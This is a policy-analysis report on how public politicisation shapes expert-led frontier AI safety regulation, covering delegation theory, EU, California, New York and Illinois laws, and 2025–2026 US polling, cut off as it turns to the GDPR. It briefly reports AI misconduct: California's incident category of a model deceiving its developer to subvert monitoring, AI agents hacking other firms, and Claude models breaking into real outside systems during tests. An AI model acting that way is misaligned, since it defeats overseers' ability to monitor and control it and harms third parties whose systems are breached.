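# How public politicisation changes what expert-led AI safety regulation can achieve

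## Expert regulation of AI safety and what it means to politicise it

AI safety regulation consists of rules for preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Such harm could come from a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Most of the rules apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies develop. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. These laws leave it to agencies, panels of scientists and, to a large extent, the developers themselves to decide what a safe model is.

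Political scientists call regulation technocratic when experts working at a distance from elections set most of its content. It runs most smoothly when few other people care about the issue. An issue becomes politicised as it attracts more public attention, more disagreement and a wider range of people to the dispute. The effects on safety rules are hard to predict. Public pressure can get a legislature to act after industry lobbying has stalled it. It can also take a technical decision away from the people equipped to make it, or tie a rule so closely to one party that the other repeals it.

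### Why legislatures delegate

Delegation is the transfer of decisions from elected politicians to a body of experts or officials. This seems odd, since politicians compete hard for power and then give some of it away. Majone (1998) reviewed the usual explanations in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* and found most of them true but insufficient.

The oldest explanation for delegation is that specialists have the knowledge to design a policy in detail and keep adjusting it as conditions change, which politicians lack. Majone found this largely unconvincing, because elected politicians write extremely detailed tax law and a parliamentary committee that lacks knowledge can hire a consultant. His objection probably has less force for AI than for tax, because very few independent evaluators can assess a frontier model. There is also some evidence that complexity matters in its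 own right. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that the degree of independence of France's independent administrative authorities varied with the complexity of the policy as well as with the need for a credible commitment.

Delegation also saves time. As a bill becomes more specific, it becomes clearer who would lose from each clause, and agreement gets harder. Legislators who spend longer refining one law also have less time for others. An agency can fill in the details later and revise them without a new vote. European drug approval shows how much speed can depend on who decides. *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) describes a 1975 procedure under which a company with approval in one country could ask five others to recognise it within 120 days. National regulators missed the deadlines and almost routinely objected to one another's decisions, and a 1983 revision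 did not fix this. In 1993 the EU created a single medicines agency, which worked to strict deadlines and earned an excellent international reputation. However, this example compares one expert body with many, so it offers little evidence about how experts compare with legislators.

Politicians may also delegate to an agency to avoid blame. If the agency makes an unpopular decision, they can criticise the decision themselves. But giving an agency broad power also makes the eventual rule harder to predict, which cautious legislators dislike.

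Majone put most weight on a fourth reason, commitment. A democratic government holds power for a limited time. Its members gain little from a policy whose benefits come after the next election, and they cannot bind the majority that replaces them, so people have little reason to believe their long-term promises. His clearest example is public utilities. A company cannot move a waterworks or sell it for another use, so once it has built one, politicians are tempted to please voters by forcing the price of water below its long-run cost. The company foresees this and does not build. Some economic historians think this is why nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking regulation away from city governments that could not keep their promises to investors. A regulator whom politicians cannot easily command makes such promises believable. *The Formal Independence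 of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005), which compares 17 countries and 7 sectors, describes a related motive. A government that expects to lose office may delegate to make its policy harder for its successor to reverse.

The commitment argument was made about utilities, where the worry is that politicians will be too harsh on firms, but in AI safety the worry is mostly that they will be too lenient. A government facing an election or a foreign rival might approve a model that failed its tests. A rule against catastrophe delays products and angers employers immediately, while its benefit is that something does not happen, perhaps years later. Majone's remarks on pollution are closer to this situation than his remarks on water prices. He argued that governments policing their own industries under an international agreement are tempted to go easy on domestic firms, so a strict rule is more credible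 when a supranational body enforces it.

Delegation also has drawbacks, because experts may not want what the legislature wanted and voters cannot remove them. Majone proposed holding regulators more firmly to account without reducing their independence, but this has never satisfied critics of technocracy.

### What an AI safety regulator has to judge

The definitions in the statutes give a fair idea of what AI safety regulation involves. *California SB 53* (2025) concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

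Setting the numbers in a safety rule is easier than deciding what counts as expert-level help with building a weapon and how to test for that help without building one. The usual method is a capability evaluation, a structured test in which specialists try to draw out the most dangerous performance a model can give. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers used clumsy prompts or the wrong tools. The developer then writes a risk assessment, using the test results and the planned safeguards to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. The regulator has to judge whether that argument holds and which tests are missing.

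Incident reports raise similar difficulties. California's list of critical safety incidents includes cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside any test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. An official with a few thousand lines of logs must work out whether the model deceived anyone or malfunctioned, and then how much the risk has grown.

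The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to demand access to an AI model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers) and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the same level of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, presumably to stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must review that person's contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

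A parliamentary committee seems unlikely to do any of this. Even the most mechanical parts of these laws need regular review. California counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A fixed threshold becomes outdated, so the statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

Yet part of the job is political. An evaluation can estimate how likely a model is to help a poisoner, but it can't determine how much of that risk a society should accept in return for cheaper software or better medicine. The figure of 50 casualties is a political choice, and so is every judgement that a residual risk is "acceptable". When a legislature delegates the measurement to experts, it usually delegates some of these choices too, and much of the dispute over expert regulation is about delegating the choices.

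### Who decides at present

The EU has given a public body the most power. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and then order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion.

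These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice", but the Office sent its first requests for information, a more formal tool, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed whether the Act covered this, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The staff is small for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

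California's SB 53 leaves the central judgement about safety to large developers, and no state official approves a model before release. Each developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must follow the framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, normally within 15 days, and confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

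New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's definitions but adds a regulator. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance at the developers' expense, and the department will have a broad power to write further rules, which California's agency lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines run from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, auditors from outside both the company and the government will do part of the judging there. All these state laws are under threat of preemption,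 in which a federal measure overrides state laws on the same subject.

The national AI institutes in Washington and London have expertise but no power to compel developers. In 2025 the US Commerce Department gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation its present name and assigned it to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to monitor risks. But Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) observed in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain declined to regulate the development of frontier models, and that a new government promised to fill the gap but had not done so by mid-2025.

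"Expert-led" therefore means different things in Brussels and California. In Brussels, officials have discretion, and a campaign or a minister can pressure them over how they use it. California's agency has little discretion, so public pressure there is more likely to be directed at the legislature or the companies.

### What politicisation means

The most developed definition of politicisation comes from research on the European Union. For decades most citizens paid little attention to European integration and left it to ministers and officials. When that changed, scholars needed a definition that covered more than hostility towards the EU, and many settled on one with three components.

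Here, an issue is politicised when its salience, polarisation and mobilisation all grow at the same time. Salience is how visible and important the issue is to the public. Polarisation is how far opinions on it diverge, as people move from the middle to opposed positions. Mobilisation is the spread of the dispute beyond officials and specialists to parties, movements and voters. Politicisation can involve public demands for stricter tests of AI models or demands that the state leave the models alone.

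The components of politicisation can also change separately, and for AI policy it matters a good deal which one has changed. Sexual images made with AI, for example, were a highly salient issue but hardly a partisan one. Early in 2026 manipulated sexual pictures, some possibly of children, appeared on the social network X, and the Commission opened an investigation into the network's AI tool, Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU also banned AI systems that generate such material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Few AI harms are easier for the public to grasp, but no large party wants to defend the practice. In the United States, where the parties agree on very little, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 in April 2025 to pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images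 of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

Polarisation need not follow party lines either. Voters may split sharply over whether to slow AI development while each party includes people on both sides. Partisan polarisation, where the split is between the parties, is a narrower category and more dangerous for a rule that has to outlast an election.

In everyday speech, "politicising" an agency instead means interfering with it politically, as when a minister pressures its scientists or fills its board with party loyalists. Majone's use of the word is closer to this. In a 2000 article, he warned that the "politicization and parliamentarization" of the European Commission would damage its ability to make credible commitments. He was referring to the growing influence of party politics on a regulator. Such interference can escape public attention, for example when a government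 underfunds a testing body and no newspaper notices. It is also possible for a country to argue fiercely about AI while its regulator works undisturbed. Using separate terms for public politicisation and political interference makes it easier to examine how one affects the other, since public politicisation may lead politicians to interfere or may deter them because too many people are watching.

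### Four yardsticks

The question of whether politicisation is "good for AI safety" combines several others, and their answers can conflict. The first is whether a legislature or agency adopts a rule at all. The others concern the rule's strictness, precision and durability. Strictness is how much the rule requires of developers and how heavy its penalties are. Precision is how closely the rule fits the risk. An imprecise rule burdens harmless activity, misses dangerous activity, or does both. Durability is whether the rule and the body that applies it survive changes of government and public opinion.

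A law's strictness is easy to confuse with its precision, and people in a dispute have reasons to confuse the two. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it was imprecise, imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. A company that wants a weaker law will often also complain of imprecision, because that sounds better than asking for a less strict law.

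A hypothetical rule shows how one event can move the measures in different directions. Suppose a bill on biological weapons, in committee for two years, would require an agency to test every new frontier model before release. Volunteers with no laboratory training would attempt a set of harmless stand-in tasks, one group with the model's help and another with only a search engine. If the group using the model did better by more than a set margin, the developer would have to add safeguards and have the model retested. The agency would choose the margin and revise it twice a year.

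Then an AI agent shuts down a hospital network and several patients die. The story fills the news for weeks, and the bill becomes law within a month, so adoption goes from nothing to complete. Strictness also rises, because during the debate members multiply the fines by ten and add a ban on releasing any model "able to attack critical infrastructure".

Politicisation makes regulation less precise. A ban on models that can find holes in a hospital's software denies them to attackers, but also to the security staff who would use them to find and close those holes. Legislators also want a firm number to show their voters, so they write the biological margin into the statute, where the agency cannot change it when better tests arrive.

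The law may or may not last. If both parties voted for it and the public remembers the hospital, nobody will want to be responsible for repealing it, and the badly drafted ban will last as long as the useful test. If one party passed it over the other's objections, the other may repeal both the ban and the test after winning the next election.

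## Measuring politicisation, and how politicised AI is

Scholars of European integration have tried to measure salience, polarisation and mobilisation, mainly to find out whether the EU has become more politicised since the early 1990s. They agree on these components but not on how to measure or combine them. Lobo and Karremans point out in *Revisiting the politicization of the EU* that this makes the studies hard to compare. Anyone measuring the politics of AI has the same problem. A campaigner can pick one poll to show that voters badly want regulation and another to show that they hardly think about it.

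### Adding or multiplying

The political scientist Christian Rauh added the components together in an index covering the six founding countries of what became the EU. For salience, he measured the monthly share of articles in one leading newspaper per country that had the EU in the headline. For mobilisation, he used monthly counts of protests aimed at the EU or its policies. For polarisation, he calculated the variance and kurtosis of answers to the Eurobarometer, a regular EU survey that asks people whether they support their country's membership. Variance measures how far answers lie from the average. Kurtosis is high when most answers cluster in a central peak and low when they split into two opposed groups.

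Protests and percentages come in different units, so Rauh standardised each series before adding:

standardised score = (this month's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

A score of 0 is an average month, and 2 is a month two standard deviations above average. On this index, EU politicisation rose from the early 1990s, mostly because opinions on membership grew further apart, with short spikes around elections, enlargements and treaty changes.

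Hutter and Grande (2014), in *Politicizing Europe in the national electoral arena*, multiplied instead:

politicisation = salience × (polarisation + actor expansion)

Actor expansion is another name for mobilisation. The formula multiplies by salience because a quarrel nobody notices is not politicised, however bitter it is. *Politicising immigration in times of crisis*, which covers 61 elections in 15 countries, leaves out actor expansion and multiplies salience by polarisation alone. Hutter and Grande coded newspaper coverage from the two months before national elections in five West European countries between 1970 and 2010. In later work with Hanspeter Kriesi, they found no clear trend and wrote of "punctuated politicisation", which comes and goes. Part of the disagreement with Rauh probably comes from the material, since parties can say little about Europe during a campaign while the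 public's survey answers diverge.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a researcher scores four AI issues from 0 to 10 on each component and, to keep the arithmetic simple, does not standardise the scores.

| Issue | Salience | Polarisation | Mobilisation | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made with AI | 8 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 32 |
| Slowing down AI development | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 80 |
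| Federal preemption of state AI laws | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| How to count training computation | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 11 |

Sexual images and a slowdown are equally salient and differ only in polarisation. Adding salience and polarisation makes the slowdown 1.5 times as politicised as sexual images. Multiplying them makes it 2.5 times as politicised, because at a salience of 8 each extra point of polarisation adds eight points to the product but only one to the sum.

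The dispute over how to count computation shows the weakness of adding the scores. Only specialists have heard of it, yet its total equals that of a front-page scandal. Multiplying the scores puts it at the bottom, which fits its current place in politics. However, a researcher who looked only at the product would not see that the issue could become politicised as soon as newspapers covered it.

Preemption and sexual images score the same on both indices, although a legislature would find it easy to ban the images and very hard to settle preemption. Judging what a legislature can do therefore requires looking at the components of the indices separately.

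Neither index shows whether a division follows party lines. Suppose that in a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 100 people want to pause AI development. Each party might be evenly split, or every Democrat might want the pause and every Republican oppose it. The variance and kurtosis for the whole group are the same in both cases. Polls on AI are therefore most useful when they report results by party.

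### How much attention AI gets

Most Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI before the events of summer 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the share as 78% in February and March and 76% in June and July. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in the first round and 1,320 in the second, most of them the same people.

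Having heard of an issue is a weak sign of caring about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Respondents who thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI made up 27% of the sample, but only 6% of the sample listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher.

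Attention in politics and the press rose in steps over the year:

- May: US and Chinese leaders discuss AI safety at a summit in Beijing. The release of two powerful models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already made AI and cybersecurity much more visible in Washington, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.
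- 30 July to 9 September: Anthropic discloses four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions describing a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).
- September: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, gives a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade. The Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention in *AISN #81* (September 2026).
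- October: the same organisation's newsletter leads with fears of a "Hackpocalypse", a wave of cyberattacks driven by AI.
- 3 November: Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections, after campaigns in which AI was an issue in several important races.
- Late November: AI companies face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems, according to the contents page of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026).

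Pollsters asked many questions about catastrophe in autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An October poll by the AP-NORC Center, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

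The polls behind June's 27% and September's 73% asked different questions, so the gap does not show that fear nearly tripled. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely. Quinnipiac asked about concern over a potential threat, and people can worry about a danger they think improbable. In a poll for Politico on 13–15 September, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, including people who called the risk only moderate.

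Quinnipiac's repeated question is better evidence of change. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the break-ins and the resignation, the figure was 53%. The summer's events made AI more prominent, but they don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about its effect on their own lives.

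### Where the parties agree

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the parties had converged by June 2025. That month, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited had risen among Democrats from 31% in 2021 to 51%, and had fallen among Republicans by 9 points since 2023 to 50%. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey from July 2026 found similar agreement, with 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats seeing risks to society from AI.

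The match between Democrats and Republicans in Pew's figures could reflect lasting agreement, or it could be the point where two opposite trends cross. If Democrats keep growing more worried and Republicans less, the match will be brief. Annenberg's summer survey shows some signs of this, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, though a 5-point gap is small for samples of this size.

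Voters in both parties also want regulation. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, as Balara reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). When asked what regulation should prioritise, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Voters under 30 were 22 points less likely to choose protection than those over 65, a much wider gap than the one between the parties.

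The table sets out the party figures for questions like these, together with some on which the parties divide.

| Question | Source and fieldwork | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Put protecting the public before innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
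| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 54% | about 33% |
| US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% |

The parties partly agree on whether government has done "too little". Majorities of both said it had, and fewer than one in ten in either party said it had done too much, but the gap between the parties is still 22 points. Republicans were answering about a government their own party ran, so some of those who said "about the right amount" may have been defending the president more than judging AI policy.

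Some of the boldest claims of cross-party agreement come from organisations that want regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, calls partisan differences "negligible" and reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. Independent polls broadly support these findings, but at least on Annenberg's question, they don't support calling the differences "negligible".

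A larger study suggests that left-right ideology does little to shape what people want from AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Their conjoint experiment made people choose between whole packages instead of approving each good thing separately. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary AI regulations, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the features were random, the effect of each one can be measured by how much it changed how often people chose a proposal.

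Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, a gap roughly four times as large as the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, where people also preferred government rules to company rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that left-leaning respondents would favour government rules more than right-leaning ones, but they found no such effect. People's views depended much more on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was.

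This is good evidence that views on AI had not yet merged with older views about markets and the state. It is weaker evidence about parties, because the researchers measured ideology with three questions on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, and many Americans follow a party without holding its economic views. The three settings also did not include a frontier model causing a catastrophe.

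### Where they split

Americans in the same experiment showed no clear preference between national and international rules. A partisan divide in the Fox News poll helps to explain why. Voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate with other countries, but six in ten Democrats wanted coordination and six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. An average near the middle can reflect indifference or two opposing camps, so Rauh looked at how opinion was distributed as well as its average.

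Competition with other countries also seems to weaken support for strict rules. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Politico poll, taken the same month, only 43% would accept falling behind other countries in exchange for safer systems, while 37% would take the risk to keep the American lead, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) quotes Politico's finding that Donald Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the drop from 86% to 43% is not a clean measure of the effect of mentioning a rival. Still, a drop that large suggests that much of the agreement on safety depends on China not being mentioned.

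Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). When Quinnipiac offered a choice of four speeds, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A politician who wants to speak for the majority could therefore support very different policies. Slowing down could mean requiring tests before release, which might delay a model by a few months, or setting an international limit on computing power.

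Republicans and Democrats also disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Republicans trusted the United States more than Democrats did, and Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country. These answers probably reflect who was in charge more than anything either government had done about AI.

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their opinions of companies. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans. Anthropic, new to the poll in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point, although the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons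 and mass surveillance. These gaps could make opinions of regulation more partisan if voters come to see a safety rule as favouring one company or punishing another.

Yet neither party owned AI safety the way parties own abortion or taxes. Fox News (2026) reported that in April 2026, 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. In a spring survey reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. The centre stressed that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, with gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation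 and the economy. But 65 points is still a large gap, and it shows how readily people fall back on party once a question names a politician, even on a subject where their own opinions are close.

### Who has joined the dispute

Polls can't measure mobilisation, since it concerns who takes part. Rauh measured it by counting protests. For AI in the United States, it is easier to look at campaign money and candidates, and in 2026 there was far more of both than a purely specialist issue would attract.

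The best-known contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), made Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws, its top target. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but he had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, according to a lawyer for Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation. The super PAC's spending against Bores also helped make AI safety national news.

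*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories in November. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, presents this as a striking success. However, six races is a small number, a committee can choose contests it expects to win, and it was a very good year for Democrats generally.

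By late 2026, AI was well known in the United States and had drawn in parties, donors and campaign groups. Voters disagreed along party lines on some AI questions but largely agreed on the basic question of whether to regulate it. On Hutter and Grande's formula, AI would score well above a specialist issue, but the agreement on regulation would lower its score, as would the small number of people who ranked AI near the top of their concerns.

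### Why support in a poll may not decide a vote

People can tell a pollster that companies should meet safety standards without giving up anything else they want, such as a candidate they prefer on taxes or abortion. AI can decide someone's vote only if they care about it more than most other issues, the candidates differ on it, and they know that the candidates differ.

These conditions quickly reduce a majority to a small number of voters. In a district of 100,000 voters that matched Quinnipiac's poll, 86,000 would want independent safety standards. If 6% of the district's voters put AI among their top two issues, as in The Argument's poll, at most 6,000 of those 86,000 would remain. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from around the start of March, 33% thought both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Excluding those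 shares leaves about 2,600 voters, many of whom would have voted for the same party anyway. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people who care most about AI see the parties as everyone else does. A few hundred votes can still decide a close race, though not a safe one.

The New York primary result is weak evidence of what the district thought about AI safety, because the candidates didn't differ much on the issue. Lasher had co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so a voter who cared only about AI safety could have supported either candidate.

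In a survey around the midterms that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with the 6% in The Argument's poll. Most of the gap is probably due to how the questions were asked. The Argument let people name only two issues, while the election poll let them call any number of things a major factor. The election poll also put AI together with data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills. Some of the gap may be real, because the summer's events and the campaign came between the two polls. Even in the election poll, higher shares of voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had played a role but had not decided most people's votes, except in some local races and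 ballot measures.

Broad but shallow support still helps a legislator who wants a safety law somewhat, because voting for the law carries little risk when 86% of the public approve of its aim and hardly anyone thinks the government has regulated too much. But voters whose support is shallow don't punish a legislator who lets the bill die in committee.

Opinion can harden when people can see the thing they are asked about. Between Annenberg's two surveys, four months apart, the share saying that government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, with increases of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compared AI with abortion in 2022. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion,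 polls had shown that doing so would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans.

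## How public attention weakens industry's control over rules

When most voters support a safety law but few would change their vote over it, the people who care most about its details have a big advantage. In AI, many of those people work for the companies the law would bind. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, and many concluded that companies lose influence over a rule as more people pay attention to it.

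### Who joins the fight

E. E. Schattschneider made the basic argument in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). Most political conflicts begin among a few people while a much larger crowd looks on. Onlookers who join in rarely split in the same proportions as the people already fighting, so the result depends on how many join. The winning side therefore wants to keep the conflict small, while the losing side has a reason to bring in more people.

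Suppose thirty lobbyists are asking a committee to weaken a bill on testing AI models, and three campaigners are asking it to strengthen the bill. Then newspapers report on the bill, and 10,000 constituents write to the committee's chair, 7,000 of them asking for a stronger law. The lobbyists' advantage in numbers now matters much less. The debate may also shift from the cost of a test to whether an AI model could shut down the constituents' hospital. Schattschneider thought that the power to define what a conflict is about mattered more than any other.

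James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) explains why some groups try to influence a policy from the start and others don't. It sorts policies by who bears the costs and who benefits. A company that could lose a billion dollars because of a rule will hire lobbyists, but a citizen whom the rule would make slightly safer probably won't even write a letter.

| | Benefits spread over many people | Benefits concentrated on a few |
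|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many people** | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions | Client politics, such as a subsidy for one industry |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety standards | Interest-group politics, such as a law on strikes |

Safety rules for frontier developers distribute costs and benefits in the same way as car safety standards. A handful of companies pay for the tests and delays, while everyone benefits from a lower chance of catastrophe. Wilson thought such laws could pass only with a policy entrepreneur, someone who acts for people who haven't organised. An entrepreneur might expose a scandal, put the law's opponents on the defensive, or connect the law with widely shared values. Ralph Nader played this role for American car safety in the 1960s.

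AI rules can also fall into other categories in Wilson's table. If a strict limit on AI development made software more expensive and shrank people's pensions, its costs would be widespread, like its benefits, and the politics would be majoritarian. Federal preemption of state AI laws is closer to client politics, because developers gain a great deal from it and everyone else bears a little more risk. A rule that mainly kept new competitors out would also be client politics, even if its supporters called it a safety rule.

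In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) examined how companies get the rules they want when few people are watching. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them, so parties and legislatures mostly leave the subject alone and managers get to make the rules. Culpepper found that managers had this power because of their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not because of campaign donations.

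Legislators have reasons to defer to companies. Learning takeover law wins them few votes, and a rule that damages a large employer could lose them some. The companies also know the subject and offer their advice for free. Sometimes an informal working group does most of the drafting. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, gives the example of Britain's Cadbury Committee, which let senior managers help write the "best practices" for their own conduct. California similarly relies on AI developers' own safety frameworks.

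Once voters care about an issue, legislators can lose an election for following a company's advice, so they look for other advice. Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Scandals can raise salience quickly. According to Prospect's review of *Billionaire Backlash*, a later book by Culpepper and Taeku Lee, scandals turn vague public dislike into outrage and make it embarrassing, for a while, to side with lobbyists. A disaster alone may not lead to strong rules. In Culpepper and Lee's account, even the 2008 financial crisis did not by itself produce them for banks.

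Quiet politics, in which rules are made with little public attention, should suit AI developers especially well because few outsiders can assess a frontier model. But independent regulators also benefit when the public defers to experts. If people stop trusting a developer's engineers, they may also distrust the state's engineers, particularly those who used to work for the developer. Public attention could therefore weaken expert regulators as well as the industry.

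### How Snowden changed Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is probably the best-studied test of Culpepper's argument. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012 to replace a directive from 1995. Under the proposal, companies would need people's explicit consent to collect their data, and national authorities could fine companies up to 2 percent of their worldwide turnover.

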